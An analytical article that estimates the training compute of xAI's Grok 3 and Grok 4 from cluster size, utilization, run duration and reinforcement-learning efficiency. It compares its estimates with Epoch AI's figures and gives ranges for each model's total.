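Today's GPU totals for Colossus include Colossus 2, which xAI started building in Memphis in March 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows no computing capacity there until October 2025, when 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100-equivalents, came online. Epoch AI estimates that the site had reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW by June 2026, about four times the size of Colossus 1, and projects 1.8 million H100-equivalents for early 2027. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in September that the company was heading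 for 1.44 million GPUs in all. No Colossus 2 chips were available for Grok 3's pretraining or for Grok 4 before its launch. Using the 1.44 million figure for Grok 3 would overstate the number of chips by a factor of more than 14.

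## Calculating Grok 3's training compute

The simplest hardware estimate puts Grok 3's pretraining at about 3e26 FLOP, while Epoch AI's estimate is 4.6e26. Both assume 100,000 H100s, so the difference comes from assumptions about how long the chips ran and what fraction of their peak speed xAI achieved.

### The hardware calculation

A simple estimate uses 100,000 H100s, each with a BF16 peak of 1e15 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilization for three months. The 40% is the middle of Epoch AI's typical range. Three months fits between the start of September 2024 and early January 2025, leaving about a month for setup, failures and other work.

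100,000 × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 s) = 3.1e26 FLOP

The reported 200 million GPU-hours give 2.9e26 FLOP at the same utilization. This agrees with the first result because the two calculations are almost the same. On 100,000 chips, 200 million GPU-hours amount to 83 days, only a week less than the run length used in the first calculation.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at the values above.

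| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 30% | 2.3e26 | 50% | 3.9e26 | 1.7 |
| Duration | 60 days | 2.1e26 | 122 days | 4.2e26 | 2.0 |
| Chips (average over the run) | 80,000 | 2.5e26 | 116,000 | 3.6e26 | 1.4 |
| Number format | BF16 | 3.1e26 | FP8 | 6.2e26 | 2.0 |

The low chip count would apply if a fifth of the cluster was doing other work, and the high count if another 100,000 chips were added for the last two weeks. Using the launch-day figure of 200,000 GPUs for the whole run gives 6.2e26 FLOP, the same as assuming FP8 training.

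Duration matters most. Its range in the table is as wide as the number format's, and there is less evidence to narrow it, since xAI has published neither the run's start date nor the number of days lost during it. The table also overstates the effect of the number format, because the FP8 row keeps utilization at 40% and real FP8 runs have fallen well short of that.

If every input except the format were at its low value, the total would be 1.2e26. If all were at their high values, it would be 6.1e26. Neither is likely, because independent errors partly cancel. Each range can be written as a factor above and below its midpoint: 1.29 for utilization, 1.43 for duration and 1.20 for chips. Independent factors combine through their logarithms:

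√((ln 1.29)² + (ln 1.43)² + (ln 1.20)²) = 0.48, and e^0.48 = 1.6

The midpoints (39% utilization, 86 days and 96,000 chips) give 2.8e26 FLOP for pretraining in BF16. Dividing and multiplying this by 1.6 gives a range of 1.7e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP. If each input range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, this range has roughly the same chance.

### The two outside estimates

The estimate of 3e26 FLOP assumes that 100,000 H100s trained Grok 3 for three months. Each H100 performs 1e21 FLOP per month at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform* on the online forum LessWrong. The estimate also matches the statement that Grok 3's pretraining used ten times Grok 2's compute, if Grok 2 used about 3e25 FLOP.

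Epoch AI's database table *Compute-intensive models* gives the higher estimate, 4.64e26 FLOP for Grok 3, and lists three inputs: the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, xAI's statement that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4, and the statement that Grok 3 used around 15 times as much as Grok 2. The table leaves the training time and utilization to a separate document, but the compute total and cluster size limit their possible values.

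1. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP, so Grok 2 used more than that.
2. Fifteen times 2.1e25 is 3.2e26, which becomes a minimum for Grok 3.
3. At full BF16 speed, 100,000 H100s would need 54 days to perform 4.64e26 operations. At 50% utilization they would need 109 days, and at 40%, 136 days.

The minimum in step 2 is uncertain because GPT-4's compute is itself an estimate, with a 90% interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25. Multiplying that interval by 15 gives a range of 1.2e26 to 6.6e26 for the minimum.

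According to *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI's Grok 2 estimate of 2.96e25 comes from statements comparing Grok 2 with GPT-4 and with Grok 3. The Grok 2 and Grok 3 estimates therefore depend partly on each other, so the Grok 2 figure can't provide a firmer minimum. The lower estimate has the same problem if it uses that figure as its baseline, although assuming that Grok 2 was slightly larger than GPT-4 would give a similar answer without it.

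### Where the extra 50% could come from

The higher estimate is 1.5 times the lower one, which is also the ratio between the two multiples that xAI gave at the launch, 15 and 10. An estimator who trusts Musk's 15 will look for a training time and utilization that fit it, and can find them. They just have to be generous:

| Period counted | GPU-hours (million) | Utilization needed for 4.64e26 in BF16 |
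|---|---|---|
| Reported GPU-hours | 200 | 65% |
| Three months on 100,000 H100s | 216 | 60% |
| September 2 to January 2, with no idle time | 293 | 45% |
| The same, plus 25,000 chips from July 22 | 318 | 41% |
| September 2 to the launch on February 17 | 403 | 32% |

**Higher utilization.** A utilization of 65% is far above what other developers have published for large runs on H100s. *Compute-intensive models* notes that NVIDIA reported 41% to 42% for Nemotron-4 340B, which it trained on up to 6,144 H100s. Meta's paper on Llama 3 gives 38% to 43% for the 405B model on up to 16,384 H100s. Those percentages measure utilization only while training is running. Dividing Llama 3.1 405B's total operations by its total GPU-hours implies a utilization of only 34%, probably because the hours include restarts and other lost time. An estimate based on total GPU-hours should use this lower kind of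 percentage.

Colossus was also several times larger than either of those clusters, and larger clusters tend to lose more time to communication and failures. Epoch AI assumed 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining on H800s in an analysis of companies' research and training compute. At that utilization, 200 million GPU-hours would yield 1.1e26 to 2.5e26 FLOP. Even if every chip ran for all 122 days, 35% utilization would yield 3.6e26 FLOP.

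**A longer run** is the easiest way to get near 4.64e26. Training started on part of the cluster in July, and Musk was describing Grok 3's training in the present tense in September. But the July start adds only about 25 million GPU-hours, and the run would still need 41% utilization with no idle time, which is demanding.

Counting up to the launch lowers the required utilization to an ordinary 32%. But pretraining ended in early January, and at least part of the next six and a half weeks went to reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of its time generating answers. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilization for this stage. If all 100,000 original chips had done only reinforcement learning from January 2 to February 17, they would have added between 0.2e26 and 0.8e26 FLOP. Adding the upper value to the basic pretraining estimate gives 3.9e26. Reaching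 4.7e26 would take all 200,000 chips at 20% utilization from the first week of January, when some of them may not yet have been running.

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have used a higher chip count as the explanation, since its database entry lists 100,000 chips. The dates don't support that explanation either, because the second 100,000 chips could have contributed at most about 34 million GPU-hours to pretraining, or 0.5e26 FLOP at 40% utilization.

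Performing 4.64e26 FLOP in 200 million GPU-hours would require a seemingly ordinary 33% utilization of FP8's higher peak throughput. Training in FP8 was also practical by then. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 in 2024, and Meta announced in April 2025 that it was pretraining Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8.

However, neither company got close to twice the operations per hour. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3e24 FLOP. It used 2.8 million H800-hours, so it averaged 1.2e18 FLOP per GPU-hour, or 33% of the BF16 peak and 16.5% of the FP8 peak. Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per GPU for Behemoth, which is 39% of the BF16 peak and 20% of the FP8 peak. FP8 may have saved both companies time compared with running the same model in BF16, but their hourly rates look like those of good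 BF16 runs. To reach 4.64e26 FLOP in 200 million GPU-hours, xAI would have needed 644 trillion operations per second per GPU, 1.65 times Meta's rate, on about three times as many chips.

Epoch AI may have assumed FP8 or something like it, judging by its Grok 4 figures of 246 million H100-hours and approximately 5e26 FLOP. These work out to 2.0e18 FLOP per H100-hour, which is 57% of the BF16 peak or 29% of the FP8 peak. However, in its analysis of research compute, Epoch AI used the 16-bit peak unless a developer specifically stated that it had trained in FP8, and xAI has not said this about Grok 3. Epoch AI may simply have estimated the hours and the operations separately.

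The fifteenfold multiple comes from a real statement, but that statement could refer to chips or compute, since Grok 3 used roughly 15 times the 6,500 chips that Musk remembered for Grok 2. If Grok 2's chips ran for about as long and as efficiently as Grok 3's, the compute ratio would also be 15. An estimate of 2.8e26 to 3.1e26 for Grok 3 would then imply about 2e25 for Grok 2, slightly below Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate instead of slightly above it. Even this higher multiple therefore gives 4.64e26 for Grok 3 only if the Grok 2 baseline is close to 3e25.

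These could be combined. For example, a run of 110 days at 42% utilization, followed by some reinforcement learning, would come to between 4.1e26 and 4.7e26 FLOP. So 4.64e26 is a reasonable high estimate but a poor central one, because it would require nearly all the available time at a utilization that smaller clusters have only just managed.

### Estimating from benchmark scores

Epoch AI's fallback, for models with few published details, is to estimate compute from test scores. The procedure, which Epoch AI used for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among others, goes like this:

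1. Collect scores on tests such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science) for models with known compute and for the models in question.
2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. To allow for better training methods, keep only models that get at least as much performance from their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family.
3. Read each unknown model's score off the curve to get a compute value.
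4. Take the median of those values across all the tests.

The curve flattens near the top, which makes it hard to estimate the compute of strong models. Suppose a test's scores run from 0% to 100%, and ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 88%. On that curve, going from 50% to 55% takes 1.3 times the compute, while going from 90% to 95% takes 2.4 times. A small difference in how two companies run the same test can therefore double the compute estimate for a model that scores near 100%.

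To measure the method's accuracy, Epoch AI removed known models from the data, refitted the curves and compared the predictions with the truth. On average they were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Some of the individual results:

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Predicted (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 times too high |
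| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 times too low |

The curve overestimates training compute when a developer gets unusually good results from little compute, as it did for DeepSeek-V2. It also overestimates compute for newer models, because methods improve over time. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because Google released it later than the other models, so its true compute was probably lower than the curve would suggest.

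Reasoning models are even worse candidates. They produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and this extra computation raises their scores without adding to their training compute. Epoch AI therefore excludes them from the method.

Using Grok 3's scores without its reasoning mode would avoid part of the problem, but it would still mean extending the curve well past the data. The largest model in the accuracy test was Llama 3.1 405B, and Grok 3 probably used about eight times as much compute. If the method were as accurate for Grok 3 as it was on average, a result of 3e26 would imply a range of 1.4e26 to 6.6e26, which is wider than the range from the hardware. Researchers also couldn't use the estimate to study how compute affects scores, because the estimate would itself be based on scores. Epoch AI recommends excluding benchmark-based estimates from such analyses.

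### What "high-precision" means

Epoch AI labels its Grok 3 estimate "High-precision" in its list of models above 1e25 FLOP and "Confident" in *Compute-intensive models*. Only "Confident" has a numerical definition, a factor of 3 in either direction, which gives a range of 1.5e26 to 1.4e27 FLOP for Grok 3.

The two sets of labels don't match exactly. Llama 3.1 405B is "Confident" in the database and "High-precision" on the list, as one would expect. But ByteDance's Doubao-pro is "Speculative" in the database and "High-precision" on the list, where the stated reason is that Epoch AI calculated its compute from parameters and data. The list's labels also don't depend only on the estimation method. Aramco Metabrain AI's figure also comes from parameters and data, and GPT-4's comes from training hardware and duration, but both are "Low-precision" on the list.

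The "Confident" label is generous for Grok 3 by the documentation's standards. It suits estimates where only the utilization is a guess, and Epoch AI says further ambiguity can lower an estimate to "Likely". Its example is MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported one week of training on one V100 but not the number format, which could change the result by a factor of four. For Grok 3, the number format, the utilization and the exact training time are missing.

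Still, the true value probably lies within a factor of 3 of 4.64e26, because the cluster's size and the dates rule out most of the alternatives, especially the higher ones. Running at their full BF16 peak without interruption from September 2 to January 2, 100,000 H100s would have performed 1.0e27 operations, which is below the top of Epoch AI's interval. Using the same factor on both sides suits a typical database entry, but for Grok 3 the range should extend further below the estimate than above it. The "High-precision" label does not mean that even the second digit of 4.64e26 is reliable.

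### A range for Grok 3

A defensible range for Grok 3's training compute is 2e26 to 5e26 FLOP, with a best estimate of 3e26. These figures cover all training of the model as launched, though pretraining accounts for most of the compute.

The lower end of the range assumes that Grok 3 used ten times as much training compute as Grok 2. xAI's chart put Grok 2 slightly above GPT-4, and ten times Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate is 2.1e26 FLOP. The hardware calculation allows values as low as 1.7e26, but these require a short run or poor utilization. If the multiple of ten is right, they would also mean that Grok 2 used less compute than GPT-4.

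The upper end of the range, 5e26, is high enough to include Epoch AI's estimate. It is above the 4.4e26 from the sensitivity calculation because that calculation covers only pretraining and assumes BF16, while some reinforcement learning certainly took place before the launch and FP8 may have provided a modest gain. A figure much above 5e26 would require several favorable assumptions at once.

The central value is consistent with the better-supported inputs: the multiple Musk gave for completed pretraining, 100,000 chips, and a utilization that other companies have reached. It does not depend on the figure of 200 million GPU-hours, which may have originated as a guess.

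The model's size allows a rough check of the two compute estimates. If Grok 3 has 3 trillion parameters and uses a quarter of them for each token, 3e26 FLOP corresponds to 67 trillion training tokens, counting repeats, and 4.64e26 FLOP corresponds to 103 trillion. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion. Both token counts are high enough to suggest that xAI repeated data, generated some of it, or used a larger share of the parameters per token. The lower estimate requires less of any of these, but this is only slight evidence in its favor because the active share is unknown.

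Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model in the organization's dataset with an estimate above 1e26 FLOP, which is the model's best-known distinction. This holds across the range, since even the low end is 2e26 FLOP. The choice of estimate matters more in comparisons with models that used similar amounts of compute. A model trained with 4e26 FLOP would rank above Grok 3 on the central estimate but below it on Epoch AI's, so a ranking of the two should give the ranges along with the point estimates.

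## What reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" means for Grok 4

Most of Grok 3's training compute went to pretraining. For Grok 4, xAI added a large stage of reinforcement learning (RL) and described its size only as "at pretraining scale". This most likely means that RL took about as many GPU-hours as pretraining, roughly 200 million. Those hours would add only about 6e25 to 1e26 FLOP to a pretraining base of 3e26 FLOP, because a chip performs far fewer useful operations per hour in RL.

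### xAI's statements

In its launch post of July 9, 2025, xAI wrote that it had used its 200,000-GPU cluster for reinforcement learning that "refines Grok's reasoning abilities at pretraining scale". It said that new infrastructure and algorithms had "increased the compute efficiency of our training by 6x", and that it had collected problems with checkable answers in many fields besides mathematics and coding. The run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously".

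xAI didn't name the model or the stage of training behind the word "previously", and others have filled the gap in different ways. The Information reported that xAI had spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, also describe a roughly tenfold jump in RL compute between the two models.

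*xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba made a bolder comparison at the launch livestream, saying the expanded Colossus had allowed ten times more RL compute than any rival model. In the automatic transcript of Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), Ba talks about putting "all two hundred thousand GPUs" into RL. This comparison and the earlier one can both be right only if Grok 3's RL was about as large as the largest RL run at any rival. xAI's main competitors don't publish how much compute their RL runs use, so nobody outside those companies can check Ba's claim.

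*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* applies the factor of ten to all of Grok 4's training. That would be about 3e27 FLOP, which would take 200,000 GPUs more than 14 months at 40% utilization. Musk's remark that Grok 4 had 100 times Grok 2's training has the same problem. Tony Wu, another co-founder, was more careful and separated pretraining compute from RL compute, saying that xAI was now putting a lot into RL, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Musk’s Grok-4 Crushes Benchmarks, Beats OpenAI & Google in RL*. The same article quotes a post by Jiayi Pan of xAI: "With Grok-4, RL is the new pre-training".

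The best evidence for how much compute Grok 4's RL used is the livestream's opening slide, about two and a half minutes into the recording. It appears to show equal pretraining bars for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and an RL bar for Grok 4 as large as its pretraining bar. If so, the 3e26 FLOP estimated for Grok 3's pretraining also applies to Grok 4's. xAI charged developers the same price for both models, which suggests they are similar in size and is consistent with equal pretraining. But a launch slide may be a rough illustration, and Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements about training are "often vague".

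### Three readings

"At pretraining scale" could mean any of the following:

1. RL used as many GPU-hours as pretraining.
2. RL used as many FLOP as pretraining.
3. RL ran on a cluster as large as the one for pretraining, for an unstated length of time.

The wording of the launch post fits the third reading well, because the sentence gives the number of GPUs and no duration. Ba also talked about chips. But the slide fits it badly, because a chart of cluster sizes would show an RL bar twice as tall as the pretraining bar. Grok 3's pretraining ran on 100,000 GPUs, and Colossus had 200,000 by the time of Grok 4.

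Equal bars favor one of the other two readings, equal FLOP or equal GPU-hours. "Compute" literally means operations, which points to FLOP, but people who work on RL usually measure it in GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues plot their results against GPU-hours throughout, including a single run of 100,000. They also write that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 H800-hours for RL, which they call 3.75% of its "pre-training compute". That comparison is also in GPU-hours, since the percentage implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining, close to the 2.8 million for the whole training of DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on.

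A practical reason for this habit is that a company can read GPU-hours off its job scheduler, while a full count of RL operations takes extra work. *Planner-R1* (2025) describes how veRL, a widely used RL program, reports utilization only for the step that updates the model, leaving out the operations used to generate the answers. An xAI engineer who needed two bars for a slide would probably have used GPU-hours.

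### How RL works

RL repeats a short cycle many times. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, a study by researchers at ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describe three stages:

1. Rollout. The model receives a batch of problems and writes several answers to each, usually 16 in ByteDance's own systems.
2. Reward. A program scores the answers, for example by running tests on the code that the model wrote. Some systems use a second model as the judge.
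3. Training. The system compares each answer's score with the others for the same problem. It then adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely, and the next cycle starts with the updated model.

The number of operations is easy to estimate. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for each token that the model writes, and six more when the training stage processes that token again:

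RL compute ≈ (2 + 6) × active parameters × generated tokens

Pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token, and RL takes eight, only a third more. The main difference between them is how long those operations take.

### Why generation leaves chips waiting

In pretraining, a chip can process thousands of tokens at once because the whole text already exists. In a rollout, the model has to generate each token before it can start on the next, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again every time.

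An H100 reads about 3.35e12 bytes per second and performs 1e15 operations per second in BF16, or about 300 operations for each byte it reads. When it writes a single answer, it does one multiplication and one addition with each two-byte BF16 parameter it reads, or one operation per byte. It therefore uses about 1/300 of its arithmetic speed and spends the rest of the time waiting for memory.

The remedy is to write many answers at once, so that the chip uses each parameter several times per reading:

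highest possible utilization ≈ answers in progress ÷ 300

With 60 answers in progress, the limit is 20%. Reaching 300 answers at once is hard with a large model and long answers, because the chip must keep and reread a record of each answer's earlier tokens (the KV cache), which takes up more of the limited memory as the answer grows. If a mixture-of-experts model uses a quarter of its experts for each token, each expert handles only 75 of the 300 answers at a time, on average.

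The model's size makes this worse. If Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, they take up 3 terabytes in FP8, while a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. One copy of the model would need at least five servers, and the connections between servers are slower than those inside them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters and notes that memory limits leave "most of the GPU's compute idle" when such a model generates text.

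The second source of waste is that some answers are much longer than others. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that 99% of the answers were complete within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 88 seconds. For almost two thirds of the rollout, the chips were either working on the final 1% of answers or idle. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that waiting for the slowest worker wasted half of all GPU time on average in one training run. He et al. measured more than 46% idleness, and in one step the GPU that finished first was idle for about 76% of the rollout.

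*RollPacker* (2025) reports utilization that peaks near 80% at the start of a rollout and falls to zero on each chip as its answers finish. That figure probably measures how busy the chip is, not what share of its peak arithmetic speed it reaches. A chip can count as busy while mostly moving data, so the 80% shouldn't be used in a FLOP estimate.

Engineers can recover some of the lost time. Reflection AI had its chips start new answers before the slow ones had finished, which mattered because its model worked on long tasks with tools. The median answer took 12 minutes, about 2% took more than an hour, and one training step in five included an answer that had taken over six hours. A method from He and colleagues sped up RL by as much as 2.6 times, partly by guessing several tokens ahead based on answers the system had written in earlier rounds.

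Some of xAI's sixfold efficiency gain may come from changes like these, which raise the number of operations per GPU-hour. But xAI also credited algorithms, and a better algorithm can help a model learn more from the same number of answers without raising GPU utilization. Multiplying an assumed RL utilization by six would therefore be a mistake.

### How many fewer operations

Commentators who estimate the FLOP used in Grok 4's RL assume three to five times fewer operations per GPU-hour than in pretraining. If pretraining ran at 40% utilization, that assumption would put RL at 8% to 13%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 5% to 20% for RL in its main text, which contains that range, but gives 1% to 10% in its appendix.

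The factor of five comes from the prices developers paid for Grok 4, which were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025). A model reads input many tokens at a time, much as in pretraining, and writes output one token at a time, as in a rollout. Both take about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the prices follow the cost of chip time, writing a token takes five times as much chip time as reading one.

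Price is a weak proxy. Companies set prices partly in response to competitors, and Willison points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost the same. The price may also overstate the cost of a rollout, because a chatbot has to answer quickly, which limits how many answers a chip can generate at once, and nobody is waiting for a rollout. On the other hand, the price doesn't cover the time chips sit idle at the end of each rollout.

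The price comparison also ignores the training stage. Suppose that stage runs as efficiently as pretraining and only the writing is five times slower. In units of the time that pretraining needs for one operation per parameter, each token takes:

6 + (2 × 5) = 16, compared with 8 at pretraining's efficiency

RL as a whole would then be only two times less efficient than pretraining. The price ratio alone therefore supports a discount of two.

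Measurements of real RL runs offer a better basis. The training stage accounts for six of every eight operations, or 75%. If generation takes a share *s* of the time and the rest of the cycle is as efficient as pretraining, then:

discount = 0.75 ÷ (1 − s)

In addition to the papers above, *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports measured values of *s* between 64% and 82%, which rise with the maximum answer length.

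| Source | Share of time in generation | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| *EfficientRollout*, 7-billion-parameter model | 64% | 2.1 |
| *RollPacker* | 70% | 2.5 |
| *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* | 70–80% | 2.5–3.8 |
| *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* | 64–82% | 2.1–4.2 |
| He and colleagues, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84–91% | 4.7–8.3 |

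A discount of three to five corresponds to generation taking 75% to 85% of the time, which is in the middle of the measurements. The commentators' range is therefore reasonable, even though it can't be justified by the price ratio. The models in these papers are far smaller than Grok 4, and longer answers increase the discount. He and colleagues found that generation took over 95% of the time with answers of 32,000 tokens or more, which implies a discount of at least 15.

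Reflection AI's run shows how far GPU-hours and FLOP can diverge. The company used 10,500 GB300s, among Nvidia's newest chips, for four weeks, or 7.1 million GPU-hours, and its model wrote more than 100 million answers. The model has 23.4 billion active parameters. Assuming an average of 50,000 tokens per answer:

8 × 23.4e9 × 100e6 × 50,000 = 9.4e23 FLOP

Each chip can run at about 2.5e15 FLOP/s in BF16, so together they could have performed 6.4e25 operations in that time. Their utilization was therefore around 1.5%. The formula leaves out some work, such as the extra arithmetic that long texts require, but doubling the total would raise utilization to only about 3%.

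Pretraining the same model on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3e24 FLOP, which would take 1.9 million GPU-hours on the same chips at 20% utilization. Reflection AI's RL was thus nearly four times as large as pretraining in GPU-hours but less than a third as large in FLOP. The company could accurately have called it RL at pretraining scale. Grok 4 also learned to use tools during RL, including web browsing and a code interpreter, so some of its chips may have similarly sat idle while tools ran.

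### The 42-day check

If Grok 4's RL took as many GPU-hours as the 200 million reported for Grok 3, the full cluster could have finished it in six weeks:

200 million GPU-hours ÷ 200,000 GPUs = 1,000 hours, or 42 days

xAI's launch posts for the two models are 140 days apart. The run would have fit easily, even on half the cluster, where it would have taken 83 days. Some slack was necessary, because Colossus had other work. Musk said at the Grok 4 launch that xAI was already training its next foundation model and expected to finish within weeks.

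Equal FLOP is much harder to fit in. With a discount of three to five, RL would need 600 million to 1 billion GPU-hours to match pretraining:

| Reading | RL GPU-hours | Days on 200,000 GPUs | RL compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal GPU-hours | 200 million | 42 | 6e25 to 1e26 |
| Equal FLOP | 600 million to 1 billion | 125 to 208 | 3e26 |
| Same cluster, for example for 10 days | 48 million | 10 | 1.4e25 to 2.3e25 |

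At the low end of the discount range, an equal-FLOP run would have occupied nearly the whole cluster between the Grok 3 and Grok 4 launches. At the high end, there wasn't enough time for one. The run would fit comfortably only with a discount of about two, at which it would take 83 days. Equal GPU-hours is therefore the best reading, given this timing, the slide and the habit of counting RL in chip time. The third reading remains possible, and under it RL could have added almost nothing to the total.

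The addition of between 6e25 and 1e26 FLOP depends on the discount. A discount of 2.1 instead of 3 raises the upper end to 1.4e26 FLOP, and a discount of 8.3 instead of 5 reduces the lower end to 3.6e25 FLOP.

A run of this size also needs enough suitable problems, which Wu described at the livestream as increasingly scarce, since a problem is useful only if the model sometimes gets it wrong and a program can reliably check the answer. With 750 billion active parameters, 6e25 to 1e26 FLOP corresponds to 10 to 17 trillion generated tokens, or 500 to 830 million answers of 20,000 tokens each. If the model generates 16 answers each time it is given a problem, it would go through a set of one million problems about 30 to 50 times. He et al. put the usual number of passes at 50 to 100, so the run doesn't require an implausible amount of data.

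There is also some evidence that such a split makes sense. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that RL's optimal share of a fixed compute budget rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. With 6e25 to 1e26 FLOP on top of 3e26, RL would be 17% to 25% of Grok 4's total. The ranges overlap, but this is only weak evidence because Grok 4 is thousands of times larger than those models.

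### What this implies for Grok 3

If Grok 4's RL used ten times as much compute as Grok 3's, then Grok 3's took about 20 million GPU-hours and 6e24 to 1e25 FLOP. That would be about eight days on the original 100,000 GPUs, which fits within the roughly six and a half weeks between the end of pretraining and the launch. Grok 3's RL would then have used a tenth as many GPU-hours as its pretraining, compared with 3.75% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At that size, xAI's description of it as "unprecedented" is plausible.

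These are upper limits if the ratio was "over" an order of magnitude. They would also be too high if xAI was comparing GPU-hours and had made its RL system faster between Grok 3 and Grok 4. For example, if each GPU-hour performed 2.5 times as many operations for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, a tenfold increase in GPU-hours would mean a 25-fold increase in FLOP. Grok 3's RL would then have used 2.4e24 to 4e24 FLOP.

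Even on the equal-FLOP reading, Grok 3's RL would have used 3e25 FLOP, a tenth of its pretraining compute. That is far less than the 1.6e26 FLOP difference between the central estimate for Grok 3 and Epoch AI's estimate.

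## Estimating Grok 4's total compute, energy and cost

Training Grok 4 probably took about 4e26 FLOP, including pretraining the base model that xAI then refined with RL. Epoch AI estimates about 5e26. By either estimate, xAI may have already done most of this computation for Grok 3, so the estimates of compute, electricity, money, water and emissions all depend on whether that work is counted.

### Whether xAI pretrained Grok 4 separately

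xAI hasn't said whether Grok 4 has a base model of its own or uses Grok 3's. Most of the evidence favors a shared one. The launch slide appears to show equal pretraining for the two models, and their prices match. xAI's launch post credits Grok 3 with the advance in pretraining and Grok 4 with the advance in RL, and it mentions no new pretraining run. Musk's remark that Grok 5 would be twice the size of both, which IBTimes UK reported, also fits a single base model.

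According to Metacast's transcript of the livestream, Grok 4 is "based on version six of our foundation model", and version seven was due to finish training that month and then go through RL. xAI therefore numbers its base models separately from its products. It is unclear which version Grok 3 used. If it was also version six, the two models share a base, but if it was version five, xAI must have pretrained a new one for Grok 4.

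There was enough time for a second run. Pretraining of Grok 3 ended around January 2, 2025, and Grok 4 came out on July 9. With 100,000 chips until February 17 and 200,000 after that, Colossus could have delivered:

(100,000 × 46 days + 200,000 × 142 days) × 24 hours = 792 million GPU-hours

Another pretraining run of 200 million GPU-hours and an equally long RL stage would have taken half of the ceiling. But version seven, Grok 3's own RL, experiments and the chatbot's users also needed chips in those months. The cluster may also have had fewer chips, since SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that, according to xAI, the count passed 200,000 only in May. If the cluster had 150,000 chips until the start of that month, the ceiling falls to about 704 million GPU-hours. A second pretraining run would still have been possible, but it is better to assume that Grok 3 and Grok 4 shared a base model.

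### Three ways to count the base model

With 3e26 FLOP for pretraining and 6e25 to 1e26 for Grok 4's RL, the counting rule can change the answer by a factor of more than ten:

| Treatment of the 3e26 FLOP | Result (FLOP) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6e25 to 1e26 | The RL that xAI added for Grok 4 |
| Counted once | 3.6e26 to 4.0e26 | All the training behind Grok 4 |
| Counted again, for Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 6.6e26 to 7.0e26 | Both models together, if each had its own pretraining run |

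If Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a base model, the last row counts one training run twice. Adding the published totals for the two models would make the same mistake. Grok 4's own total is the same whether or not they share a base, as long as any separate run for Grok 4 was as large as Grok 3's.

Epoch AI's database counts the base model once, since its totals include "pretrained base models used as components". However, its fine-tuning column covers any "unambiguous use of a pretrained model in a distinct phase of training". If xAI confirmed that Grok 4 started from Grok 3's base, a strict reading would put the RL compute in that column and leave Grok 4 with the same pretraining total as Grok 3.

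Other work from the organization follows different rules because it was meant to answer different questions. Denain and Wu add up what companies spend on training, so they count a base model only once when a company releases both the base and a fine-tuned version. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP has no separate entries for variants of one model. It does have separate rows for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, although Epoch AI notes that both probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

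### The totals side by side

| Total (FLOP) | Pretraining | RL | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6e26 to 4.0e26 | 3e26 | 6e25 to 1e26 | RL took as many GPU-hours as pretraining, with three to five times fewer operations per hour |
| About 5e26 | Not stated | Not stated | Epoch AI's published figure |
| 5.5e26 to 6.1e26 | 4.6e26 | 9e25 to 1.5e26 | As in the first row, but with Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 |
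| 6e26 | 3e26 | 3e26 | RL took as many FLOP as pretraining |
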